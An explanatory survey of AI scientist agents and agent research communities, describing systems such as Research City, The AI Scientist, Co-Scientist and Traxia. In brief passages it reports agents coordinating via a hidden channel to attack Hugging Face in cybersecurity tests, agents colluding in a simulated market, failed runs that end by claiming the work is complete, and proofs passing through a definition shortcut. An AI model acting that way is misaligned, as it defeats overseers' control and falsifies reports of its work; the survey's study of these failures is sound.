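# AI Scientist Agents and Simulated Research Communities

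## What AI scientist agents and simulated research communities are

An AI scientist agent is a computer system, built around a language model, that takes a scientific question from hypothesis to reported result with little human help. Researchers have built such systems since 2024, and some now run them in populations that share papers, review one another's proposals and compete for computing time. Other researchers use language models to imitate human scientists to study how peer review or research funding works. These projects have similar names and parts but different aims, and evidence that one works often doesn't show whether another does.

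### Agents, scaffolds and verifiers

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model reads what has happened so far, chooses an action such as searching the literature or running code, receives the result and chooses again. For research agents, *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the system, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of the work. A chatbot answering a series of questions does not qualify, because the person asking them decides each step.

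The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, keeps a memory of earlier steps and often assigns roles, so that one copy of the model plans while another writes code and a third criticises the draft. The scaffold matters when reading any test result. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a reported limit applies to a model and the system around it, and either can change.

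One example is a small machine-learning study in Research City, a system described in *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026). One person asked groups of agents to improve the pretraining of language models (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) but did not name a technique. The agents read the literature and proposed to study "growth", building a large model out of a smaller trained one instead of training the large one from scratch. One of the first groups measured a small gain. Its paper left open whether training the small model should count against the budget, and whether the gain came from what the small model had learned or from the training schedule that growth imposes.

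Another group, which had no part in the early work, then proposed and ran a stricter comparison. It rebuilt the whole training pipeline, trained models both ways under the same fixed budget, and counted the small model's training as part of the grown model's. It ran each version three times from different random starting points. The grown model finished with 17% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and reached that quality with about 30% less computing than training from scratch would need. The gap between the two methods was nearly a hundred times larger than the spread among the from-scratch runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The agents reported these numbers in a paper that does not establish what causes the effect but describes an experiment that would. Other groups that tested the same claim did not all reach the same answer, and no outside reviewer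 had examined the papers when Asaria and colleagues wrote.

The agents here did the reading, proposing, coding and writing. The scaffold ran about a hundred of them in a fixed sequence under a lead agent, and required a report that traces the origin of every number. The perplexity measurement was the verifier, the general term for anything that checks an answer without relying on the opinion of the agent that produced it. But it checks only the number, not the conclusions drawn from it. Another group in Research City found that the same kind of result led to two different conclusions about compute use, depending on how the compute was counted, and no program could decide which way of counting was right.

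The strongest verifiers are proof assistants such as Lean, which check each step of a mathematical proof against the rules of logic. A proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is wrong. However, the formal statement may differ from the claim the author had in mind. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition. Software tests and laboratory assays check less, but their results also come from outside the agent. A second language model that reads the work is a poor substitute for these checks. Ding and colleagues note that ChemCrow's developers used GPT-4 to grade the 2023 chemistry agent's results and found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

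### One agent, a research community and a simulated field

A single AI scientist agent may contain several language models. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory with six main roles: proposers, a principal investigator, a computational researcher, an experimentalist, a manager and reviewers. Together they chose a research question about calibration, wrote the control software and took measurements on quantum spins in diamond. People assembled the apparatus and set its operating limits, and a separate safety agent had to approve each experiment. The whole laboratory still counts as one AI scientist agent because its members exist only to serve a common goal. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a planner, an executor and a reviewer in such a team have no independent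 aims, so the team is the smallest unit that acts independently.

An agent research community is a population of agents that do actual research while sharing papers, reviews, messages or a budget. Asaria and colleagues count about ten thousand researchers in Research City, a few hundred of whom are lead agents with their own research approach and a lasting record. The Station, the subject of *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), is much smaller, with six agents that run on models from three companies. Each agent leaves after a limited time, and a successor running on the same model can take over its name and private notes, so a line of research can outlast the agent that began it.

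Definitions of a "society" of agents differ in how much organisation they require. Lee and colleagues require four things: individual objectives for each agent, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population whose members interact over a long time. They argue that no existing system fully meets all four requirements. The Station, for example, is too small to qualify. A looser definition is enough for most questions about research output, since six agents that build on one another's notes can produce something that six isolated agents would not.

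A simulated human field uses agents as stand-ins for real scientists. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent example, SUTO, which simulated more than 40,000 researchers across 61 worlds. In each simulated year, the researchers choose a research direction, submit papers, review one another's work, apply for grants and drop out if their budget runs out. Each agent submits a real paper from an existing collection as if it were new. The designers chose this approach so that errors in machine-written papers would not obscure the effects they wanted to study. SUTO's results are therefore about scientific institutions, such as how much extra reviewing follows when authors keep resubmitting rejected work, and not about physics or biology.

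AI scientist agents and agent research communities should be judged by whether their findings are true, new and worth having. A simulated field can succeed without any new findings if its output matches what human scientists did or would do. These standards are easily confused because some proposals aim at both discovery and simulation. *The AI Scientific Community* (Braga-Neto, 2026) proposes swarms of virtual laboratories that would imitate the behaviour of a scientific community and might also speed up discovery. The two aims can conflict because a faithful simulation has to keep the habits that slow human science down, while a designer who wants faster discovery has every reason to remove them.

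### Tasks with a score and open-ended tasks

Much of the disagreement about research agents stems from differences between kinds of tasks. In some tasks, a program can score the results. FunSearch, a system for finding mathematical constructions, works on tasks like this. A person states the problem and supplies an evaluator, a language model writes candidate programs, and the evaluator runs and scores them. Bad ideas waste little effort because nobody has to read them. Scores also make progress easy to follow. On MLE-bench, a test built from machine-learning competitions, the best result rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira.

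An open-ended task is a research question with no agreed score for measuring progress. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents tasks of this kind, each with a scope sometimes as wide as a whole field. The agents had access to papers and computing tools, and were told to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop. Within weeks they had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

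Most real research mixes the two. The agents in Research City, for example, had to work out for themselves how to turn an open-ended goal, "improve pretraining", into one with a score, "lower the perplexity within this budget". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses this difference in its scale of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments within a question and a set of actions that people have already fixed. At level 5, it identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods for itself.

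### Origins

Programs that make discoveries are older than language models. DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in the 1960s, inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory data. In the following decades, BACON rediscovered known scientific laws by searching tables of numbers for constant ratios and products. Each was a single program working on data that people supplied.

In 1981 William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt of MIT argued in *The Scientific Community Metaphor* that science succeeds because many people work at the same time and hold rival views, properties they called concurrency and pluralism. They developed a version of a programming language, Ether, to reproduce some of this behaviour, with processes that could propose, support or oppose an answer while others were still running. They were interested in problem-solving programs generally, but their proposal is the recognisable ancestor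 of today's agent research communities. Asaria and colleagues credit it as such and add that builders of language-model agents have largely set this older work aside.

The robot scientists of the 2000s combined a single reasoning program with a laboratory. The best known is Adam, which King, Rowland and colleagues built to study yeast and described in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Biologists believed that yeast carried out certain chemical reactions but did not know which genes encoded the enzymes responsible. Adam formed hypotheses about which gene encoded which enzyme, using gene databases and a logical model of yeast metabolism that covered about 1,200 genes. It then deduced that, if a hypothesis were true, a strain without the gene should respond differently to particular nutrients. Robotic equipment grew the strains, and software compared their growth curves and decided whether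 the difference was significant.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. To check part of this by hand, the team purified the proteins of the three genes Adam had picked for one enzyme, and direct assays confirmed all three. Six of the 20 hypotheses already had strong support in the literature, which Adam had missed because its database was incomplete. The team treated those six as a useful control. Adam could start over a thousand experiments a day, but its hardware and software were brittle enough that the team advised keeping a technician nearby. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs, using each round of results to choose the next compounds to test. King traces today's "self-driving laboratories" to Eve.

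Adam could form only the kinds of hypothesis its designers had planned for. Language models are less restricted because they can read papers and write code in almost any field. In 2024 the company Sakana presented The AI Scientist, which automates research from the initial idea to the written paper and its review. The first version needed a human-written template for every experiment, but the 2025 version did not. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, groups The AI Scientist with Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, two biomedical research systems in which several agents criticise and refine one another's proposals.

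As of December 2026, large groups of agents have proved research-level theorems, and in some theoretical fields agents can do much of the routine work. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10% on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 65%. Agents' ability to do open-ended research is harder to establish, and people who study them closely disagree about it.

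### The case for the idea, and the doubts

Proponents usually start with the advantages of scale. King, who led the work on Adam, argues that software agents are easier to copy and coordinate than people, so thousands or even millions could pursue rival hypotheses in parallel, criticise one another and work without fatigue. He also expects them to combine knowledge that human specialists keep apart. His example is Don Swanson's 1986 work, which used findings on blood viscosity to connect research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication had linked the two. The literature may contain many such connections, and no person can read enough of it to find them. Agents also have no career that depends on a particular theory being right.

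Gusev and Bernal Neira make the more modest argument that agents would change research a great deal just by doing incremental work cheaply, since most scientific progress consists of such work. Asaria and colleagues see a further advantage in being able to vary how research is organised. The designer of an agent research community can rerun a decade with a different share of risk-takers, which no funding agency can do. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes a new paradigm of science, though people still frame the problems, exercise critical judgment and answer for the results.

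The oldest doubt about AI scientists is whether they discover anything new. King, Rowland and colleagues raised it about their own machine, Adam, citing Ada Lovelace's remark that a computer can do only what we know how to order it to perform. Adam's discoveries may have been implicit in the way they set up the problem. They conceded that the knowledge was modest but denied that it was trivial, since one of the results may have solved a 50-year-old puzzle. The same doubt applies to language models in another form. King observes that a model trained to predict existing scientific text is rewarded for conforming to what scientists have already written, and Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 machine-generated research ideas were not duplicates. But many human discoveries also recombine known facts. King's proposed test is whether the system's contribution changed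 what people could predict, explain or do.

Checking the agents' work is also a problem. King warns that a million agents generating hypotheses could simply lengthen the queue for laboratory testing. So far, reviewers can find only limited help in the public record. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Also, only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new.

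The remaining doubt is about research judgment, the ability to choose worthwhile questions, tell strong evidence from weak and know when to change course. King thinks people are still better at this, especially at noticing when a problem has been framed wrongly. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 test of complete scientific workflows in which three quarters of the failed runs in one scaffold ended with a message that the work was complete. They add that this is evidence about particular models on a particular date, and most of the models in these tests already have successors. Asaria and colleagues suspect that a community may need less judgment from each member, because competing proposals and independent review can bring out a good question that no single planner would have picked. They have not yet tested this by comparing a community with a single planner that has the same amount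 of computing.

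## How the proposed systems form hypotheses, debate them and publish

Language models produce research ideas far faster than anyone can test them, so every design for an AI scientist agent needs a way to choose which ideas to test and which results to write up. The designs differ mainly in who or what makes these choices. In most of them, a language model judges work produced by a different model or by another copy of the same one.

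### The AI Scientist: from idea to paper

The AI Scientist works on machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer. A person names a subfield, and the system goes through four phases: ideas, experiments, manuscript and review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The first needs a template, which is a working piece of code for the system to modify, such as a script that trains a small language model, while the second writes its own code.

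In the first phase, a language model builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan. In the first version, the model also scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and drops any idea that is too close to published work. The second version begins with proposals that resemble the abstract of a finished paper, with a problem, a method and expected results.

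The second version runs its experiments as a tree search. Each node is one attempt at an experiment, with its plan, code and results. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If the code runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and a missing legend or a misleading axis also counts as a bug. The system then picks several nodes to extend at the same time. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise, it picks the working node that a language model judges most promising from its scores, training curves and plots.

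This search has four stages: a working prototype, the tuning of settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to find out what it contributes. The first stage ends when a prototype runs, and the second ends when training has stabilised on at least two datasets. The last two end when their computing budget runs out. Between stages, a language model chooses the most promising node, and the next stage grows from that node alone. This saves computing, but the search can't return to a good approach that was dropped because its early results were poor.

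A model then writes the paper into a conference template, using the notes and plots from the experiments. It searches for related work in up to 20 rounds and writes a reason for each citation. A complete run of the second version takes several hours, sometimes more than 15.

Finally, an Automated Reviewer writes five reviews following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and combines them into a decision to accept or reject the paper. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions on 1,000 papers with those of ICLR, another leading conference. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 69%. Human reviewers' balanced accuracy was 66% in a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions.

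The averages are similar, but the errors differ. The Automated Reviewer accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the human rate for this kind of error was 17%. It rejected only 17% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, compared with a human rate of 52%. The human rates come from a different set of papers, so the comparison is rough. But leniency is a serious fault in a filter for machine-written papers, because the system can write as many as its owner will pay for. The leniency also affects other results, because Yamada and colleagues used this reviewer to show that the papers improve with newer models and more computing. They also sent three papers to human reviewers at a workshop, who scored one of them above the acceptance threshold.

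The AI Scientist uses models from two companies for different jobs, not to simulate researchers with rival views. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) classifies the second version as a single agent, a manager that carries the research agenda from stage to stage. The other model calls keep no memory, so any variety has to come from the archive of ideas and the branches of the search tree.

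The same company, Sakana, has since built a successor. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Scientist* that fully autonomous research agents have a limited "ideation radius", meaning their ideas stay close to where they started, and that they tend to chase small improvements in a score. In the new design, several workers pursue different hypotheses in parallel and share their conclusions after each cycle. Within a cycle, one agent writes a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a rubric of checks, but is not allowed to run anything. A second agent then carries out the plan.

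The new system also relies less on a model's overall impression of quality. A program replaces a worker's current best only if it runs correctly and scores higher. Any final test must use data that the search did not use. An audit agent compares the paper's numbers and conclusions with a read-only copy of the results. However, agents usually draft the rubrics, so a weak experiment can still pass if the rubric is weak.

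### Co-Scientist: a tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist stops before the experiment. It gives a human scientist a ranked list of hypotheses and an overview of possible research directions, and the scientist decides what to test. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Supervisor agent that divides computing time among six specialised agents:

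- The Generation agent proposes hypotheses. It reads papers found through web search, stages debates between imagined experts, and looks for assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.
- The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. A quick first review discards obviously flawed ideas, and a fuller one checks the rest against the literature. A deeper review splits a hypothesis into its assumptions, tests each one separately and asks whether the hypothesis can survive without those that fail.
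- The Ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs.
- The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps to remove duplicates and to match related ideas against each other.
- The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or reworks the leading hypotheses, and sometimes deliberately departs from them.
- The Meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions.

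The Evolution agent enters each revised hypothesis as a new competitor instead of overwriting the old version, so a bad revision cannot displace a good original. The Meta-review agent lets the system improve during a run without retraining the model. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for a drug against amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system. If most reviewers point out that a candidate may not reach the brain, but some miss the problem, the Meta-review agent can tell all later reviewers to check for it.

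The scientist can refine the goal, review hypotheses or enter some of their own in the tournament. In a study of drug combinations for leukaemia, an expert spent less than an hour setting the goal and about three hours choosing candidates for the laboratory.

In one test, the Reflection agent's reviews depended heavily on information from outside the model. Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent ideas that other scientists had already published, which should get low marks for novelty. Its average score for these ideas was 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one.

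### What a hypothesis's rating means

Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses with Elo ratings, a method from chess. A judge only has to pick the better of two ideas, rather than score each one on a fixed scale. *EvoScientist* (2026), which describes another research system with an Elo tournament, justifies the choice on the grounds that the method needs only these comparisons and can produce a stable ranking when individual judgements are noisy.

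Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, have ratings a and b. The standard formula for A's expected score, which is its predicted chance of winning when draws are impossible, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

After the debate, A's new rating is a + K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The constant K sets how far one result can move a rating.

A new hypothesis enters Co-Scientist's tournament with a rating of 1200. If a newcomer, B, faces a hypothesis, A, rated 1300, the formula gives A an expected score of 0.64 and B one of 0.36. Assuming K is 32, a common value in chess, B gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20.5 points, if the judge prefers it. B then rises to 1220.5 and A falls to 1279.5. If A wins, the ratings move by only about 11.5 points, to 1311.5 for A and 1188.5 for B. Unexpected results therefore change ratings more, so a strong newcomer can climb quickly.

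This calculation doesn't consider whether a hypothesis is true, so a false hypothesis with a detailed, persuasive mechanism can outrank a true one that is thinly argued. If the judge prefers the false hypothesis in 64% of their debates, the ratings will drift until it is about 100 points ahead, because the formula predicts a 64% win rate at that gap. Further debates would measure the judge's preference more precisely but would add no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

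Gottweis and colleagues try to make the judge's preference better informed by comparing the leading hypotheses in debates of several turns. They found that these debates ranked good hypotheses more accurately than a simple comparison and reduced the judge's bias towards whichever idea came first in the prompt. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single comparison to save computing.

Across 203 research goals, hypotheses that Co-Scientist produced later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the system assigns these ratings itself, without independent ground truth. The agents that wrote the later hypotheses had also received summaries of earlier debates, so part of the rise may come from learning what the judge rates highly. All the agents in the study ran on Gemini 2.0, so a factual error in that model could affect the writing, reviewing and judging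 of hypotheses alike.

Expert judgments support the ratings only weakly. In a blind comparison on 11 research goals, experts preferred Co-Scientist's output overall to that of three other models. Its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst, only slightly better than the 2.5 average for all four systems. The system's designers also tested a few of its hypotheses in the laboratory, which gives better evidence of whether they are true.

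### The Virtual Lab: research by meeting

The Virtual Lab, from Stanford University and the research institute CZ Biohub San Francisco, uses conversation instead of a tournament. A human researcher first defines two agents, a principal investigator and a Scientific Critic, by giving each a title, an expertise, a goal and a role. The principal investigator then defines each specialist it adds to the team in the same way. For a project to design antibodies or nanobodies (very small proteins that bind to a target as antibodies do) against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19, the specialists included a computational biologist.

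In LLM Agent Tutorial's *The Virtual Lab*, the human researcher writes an agenda for each meeting, and the principal investigator opens with its thoughts and some questions. Each specialist answers in turn, the Critic looks for faults, and the principal investigator sums up and asks follow-up questions. After a fixed number of rounds, the principal investigator answers the questions on the agenda. For narrower jobs, such as writing a script, one specialist works with only the Critic and revises its answer after each criticism. The lab can also run the same meeting several times in parallel and have the principal investigator merge the results, to reduce the effect of any one unlucky conversation.

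The team that built the system considers the Critic essential. James Zou of Stanford, one of the team's leaders, reports in CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* that the Critic reduced hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that language models produce. He and his colleague John Pak also found that a team of agents with different roles did better than a single agent. People wrote only about 1% of the words in the project's discussions, but they had more influence than that figure suggests because they chose the problem, wrote the agendas and helped turn the agents' scripts into a working procedure.

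The Virtual Lab relies on the Critic to notice mistakes and on the principal investigator to recognise which objections matter, without votes or ratings. The differences between its agents come mainly from their role descriptions. Telling a model to act as an immunologist can draw out different parts of what it has learned, but can't supply knowledge it lacks.

### Four ways to organise a population

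All these systems organise one project at a time. A system with thousands of agents also needs a way to decide which projects to start and how to share limited computing power. Asaria and colleagues, who built Research City, distinguish three common forms of organisation and propose a fourth.

A pipeline, such as The AI Scientist, sends work through a fixed sequence of stages. It suits a project whose question is already clear, but it cannot choose between projects. A thousand pipelines running in parallel might therefore all produce versions of the same study.

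Some systems have a planner, a supervisor that decides what every other agent does next. Asaria and colleagues count Co-Scientist among them. They object that a planner must know in advance which questions will be productive, and in research nobody has all of that knowledge. Their argument follows the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that no central authority could gather the scattered knowledge needed to direct an economy or a science. The objection is weaker where the planner can learn from early results with little effort. Co-Scientist's Supervisor, for example, regularly compares how well its methods of generating hypotheses are doing and shifts computing towards the better ones.

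In a swarm, agents share an environment but have no formal institutions. They may duplicate one another's work or crowd onto the same idea (herding). They may also organise themselves in ways that nobody intended. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a hidden channel, turned it into a message board and used it to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. Within days they had coordinators, separate workstreams, recruiters and rules for vetoes. Asaria and colleagues conclude that a large population of agents will become organised whether or not its designers plan for it, so the designers should provide the organisation. One incident is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it does show that agents can organise themselves without being designed to.

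The fourth form is a society, in which agents persist over time and work under explicit rules for roles, funding, review, reputation and shared memory. It can fail as human science does, because early success can attract more funding regardless of merit and reviewers can favour safe work. Asaria and colleagues accept this risk because a designer can change the rules that produce these failures.

### A society that competes for computing time

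In the design by Asaria and colleagues, the lead agents are principal investigators, each with a role. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend promising results, and skeptics try to replicate or refute others' findings. Each investigator also has a risk tolerance, which sets how far it will stray from its laboratory's mandate. The laboratories form a "city" with a single pool of credit, counted in dollars of computing.

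Research begins with a call for proposals, which sets out a brief, a budget and a time horizon and goes to a chosen set of laboratories. Every principal investigator there either writes a proposal or declines. Those who decline have to argue against doing the work, and the city keeps their arguments on record, so whoever wrote the call can learn why the agents objected.

Three language models with different instructions then score every proposal. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is worth the risk. They score each proposal separately, because language models that compare offers tend to favour the first one. The best proposals receive grants until the budget runs out, and unspent credit returns to the pool.

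Once a project has a grant, its principal investigator directs a group of agents in a pipeline. The question is fixed by then, so the pipeline's main weakness no longer matters. The society sees only the funded proposal and the resulting report, so its institutions need to deal only with the principal investigators, not the agents under them.

Skeptics compete for the same grants as everyone else. They never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check, because language models, like people, tend to give in to peer pressure. A negative result counts as a contribution. The society holds periodic conferences where principal investigators present their results and read one another's papers. Asaria and colleagues chose periodic conferences over constant sharing because communities that share every result at once tend to converge early, sometimes on the wrong answer.

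One person, the mayor, governs the city. The mayor writes the calls, decides which laboratories receive them, sets up the judges and may grade proposals alongside them, and controls the total supply of credit. The mayor does not tell any agent what to work on, but still directs the research a good deal through the calls. In Research City, the mayor wrote each later call in response to the laboratories' papers, and the calls became narrower over time.

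Asaria and colleagues prefer rules that limit what agents can do over instructions to behave well. They cite a simulated-market experiment in which enforced rules cut severe collusion between agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a code of conduct in the prompt made no reliable difference. The Station, the smaller agent community described earlier, also enforces such a rule. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* includes instructions for a supervising agent that must reject attempts to change research topic before a fixed period ends.

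In Research City, the judge of boldness gave scores about twelve points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the other two judges. Asaria and colleagues don't yet know whether the proposals were timid or the judge was too harsh. They also concede that language models start out alike, even when they come from different companies. The roles and risk tolerances are meant to counter this, but the current mix is a first guess.

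Another difficulty is the number of proposals that agents can produce. A human scientist might spend weeks on a grant application, which limits how many anyone writes. An agent needs only a little computing, and one small call attracted nearly a hundred proposals. Possible remedies include an application fee, a cap for each laboratory and a quick first screening. When judges can see the applicants' reputations, the design adds a lottery among proposals close to the funding line, to stop early winners from taking all the credit. Asaria and colleagues also consider what would happen if a call invited proposals to improve the society's own judges or tools. Agents could rewrite calls and reviewing instructions, which are only text, but they could not enlarge the pool of computing, so the researchers regard the pool as the natural point of human control.

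Other designs give agents less freedom or fewer institutions. ClawdLab, described in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), also has laboratories led by principal investigators, but its software strictly limits the other roles. For example, a scout may only review literature, and a critic may only criticise. Only the principal investigator can start a vote on finished work or close an investigation, so the laboratory depends heavily on that agent. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), by contrast, every agent leads its own study in each round, without a prescribed workflow, and may invite others to contribute ideas or criticism.

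### Swarms of virtual laboratories

Braga-Neto proposes a community that would steer itself by mathematics instead of by grants. The method, particle swarm optimisation, imitates flocks of birds. Each "particle" is a possible solution that moves through a space of solutions. It tends to keep its direction, but it is also drawn towards the best place it has found itself and the best place that any member of the swarm has found. In the usual form of the method, a particle at position x with velocity v gets the new velocity

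v′ = wv + c(p − x) + s(g − x)

and moves to x + v′. Here p is the particle's own best position and g is the swarm's best. The weights w, c and s set the strength of habit, of its own experience and of social influence, and the usual method also multiplies the last two by random numbers.

In Braga-Neto's version, each particle is a whole virtual laboratory with agents for planning, research and evaluation. A public register records each laboratory's claims and evidence, and how far the community trusts it. Software turns this record into a list of numbers, which serves as the laboratory's position. Successful laboratories grow and unsuccessful ones shrink. An exploration rate sets how often a laboratory tries something new instead of moving towards others' successes. This rate starts high and can fall as the swarm settles on an answer.

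Such a swarm needs a measure of success, which Braga-Neto calls a fitness function. If a problem's correct answer is known, this can be the distance from it. Otherwise, he suggests that agents act as anonymous reviewers and vote for the best laboratories, much as scientists cite papers. He recognises that laboratories might then reinforce one another's errors. The formula increases this risk, because a popular mistake becomes the swarm's best position and the other laboratories move towards it.

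Pursuing several objectives at once could help, because the community might then split into rival camps. Braga-Neto also suggests mixing different models to make the agents more varied. But one of his ways to save money is to let laboratories share every agent except the planners, and shared evaluators would spread the same biases to every laboratory. He also doesn't explain how a laboratory would turn its new position, a list of numbers, back into a research plan. The proposal is a short note without results, and a working version was still in development when he wrote it.

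### Publishing by agents, for agents

A simpler way to connect research agents is to let them read one another's papers. In 2025 Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor presented AgentRxiv, a shared server for preprints, which are papers released before formal review. Asaria and colleagues cite it as evidence that shared memory between laboratories speeds up automated research. A preprint server doesn't need judges, so each agent that reads a paper has to decide for itself whether to trust it, and a wrong result can spread as easily as a right one.

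Agent4Science, a social network built by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, adds open discussion. Agents share papers there, write detailed reviews and debate them. According to the UChicago Data Science Institute, people configure the agents with different personalities and areas of expertise and then observe them. The design assumes that these differences will lead to real disagreement and useful criticism. The similarly named Agents4Science was a conference, described in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), where agents were the main authors and reviewers but people took part in both roles. *AgentPanel* (2026) describes a forum of the same name where people join the discussion directly, alongside more than 400 agents that answer questions and reply to posts.

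*Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes the most elaborate of these publishing designs. It would replace the ordinary paper with a "verifiable epistemic artefact", a record that software can check. The record lists each claim with a confidence interval, the steps of reasoning behind it and the earlier work it relies on. The agent that wrote the record signs it cryptographically, which shows who published it and whether anyone has altered it since.

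Every artefact gets a confidence score between 0 and 1. With Dogah's default weights, the formula is:

score = 0.4 × claim confidence + 0.35 × reproducibility + 0.25 × completeness of the reasoning

Dogah's example is a study that links heavy social media use with depression among students in Ghana. The average confidence in its claims is 0.796. Nobody has tried to replicate it, so reproducibility takes a neutral value of 0.5. Every claim has a complete chain of reasoning, so completeness is 1.0. The score is the weighted sum of these three values, 0.318 + 0.175 + 0.25, or 0.743.

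This example shows weaknesses in the formula. It gives the most weight to the confidence stated in the artefact itself, so an author who claimed complete certainty would raise the score to 0.825 without any new evidence. Reproducibility is an average of successes and failures, with more weight for replications that follow the original method closely. With only one attempt, the weight cancels out, so even a loose replication would move the score to 0.918 if it succeeded or 0.568 if it failed. Dogah acknowledges that agents might also pad their reasoning with empty steps to look thorough, and he relies on reviewers to catch this.

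Review in Traxia has four tiers. An agent first tests its work privately against adversarial agents that it can't inspect. Specialist agents then assess the methods and claims. Next, "red team" agents look only for flaws and earn reputation when a successful challenge leads to a revision. A qualified human researcher makes the final decision. Agents that vouch for a paper stake some of their reputation on it. They lose that stake if the journal record later shows a retraction, and they gain reputation if the result proves reproducible.

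Traxia addresses the similarity of judges more directly than the other designs. Each agent must register its underlying model's history, and the platform disqualifies a reviewer that shares too much of that history with the author. Outsiders can't check the history of a closed commercial model, so a person must vouch for the record. Dogah admits that a dishonest witness could still help someone submit a false history. The rule could also leave few eligible reviewers, since many agents run on a few commercial models. If two such agents use models from the same provider and the platform can't rule out a shared history, a person must approve the pairing.

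Traxia is a specification with a partial prototype, and Dogah reports no results from its use. The review system was still in development in June 2026, and reputation staking was only a proposal. Even if everything worked as planned, a person would still have to decide on each paper, so the number of qualified people would limit how much the agents could publish.

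## Training research agents on synthetic data

The language models behind research agents learned about science largely from published work. Papers usually report the experiment that worked and leave out the failed attempts, the bugs and the reasons for dropping an earlier plan, so a model can learn from them what a finished study looks like without learning how to produce one. Synthetic data, meaning training material made by models or programs, could supply the missing steps because software can record everything an agent does, including its mistakes.

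### Making tasks and collecting attempts

Cai and Behl (2026), in *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, tried this for machine-learning research. They object that developers often train research agents only on final outputs such as papers and code. Their own pipeline uses GPT-5 to invent tasks and then to attempt them, without human supervision:

1. GPT-5 lists 1,000 different machine-learning topics.
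2. For each topic, it describes a task and proposes a dataset. The pipeline searches Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets, for the closest match and adds some sample rows to the description. If nothing matches, it discards the task, but it allows tasks that need no dataset, such as those in game theory.
3. GPT-5 writes the files for the task, including a simple baseline solution and a program that scores new solutions.
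4. A GPT-5 agent tries the task. If something crashes, the pipeline either sends the error message back to the model for repairs or has it write the code afresh, choosing between the two at random. After a set number of failures, it drops the task.

About 500 tasks remained, and Cai and Behl aimed to collect 256 attempts at each. They kept the transcript of an attempt only if the agent had made at least one successful submission and the transcript was no longer than 48,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). This left about 34,000 transcripts, roughly a quarter of the 128,000 they had aimed for. Faults in the computing cluster caused some of the shortfall.

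These transcripts contain bugs and dead ends that a paper would omit. But the filter removes every attempt that never produced a valid submission, so the training set still overrepresents success, though less than the published literature does.

Cai and Behl used the transcripts to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them on MLGym, a set of 13 machine-learning tasks. In each task, the agent has 50 rounds to improve on a starting solution. Training raised the overall score by 9% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. The trained models beat the original Qwen3-4B on 9 of the 13 tasks.

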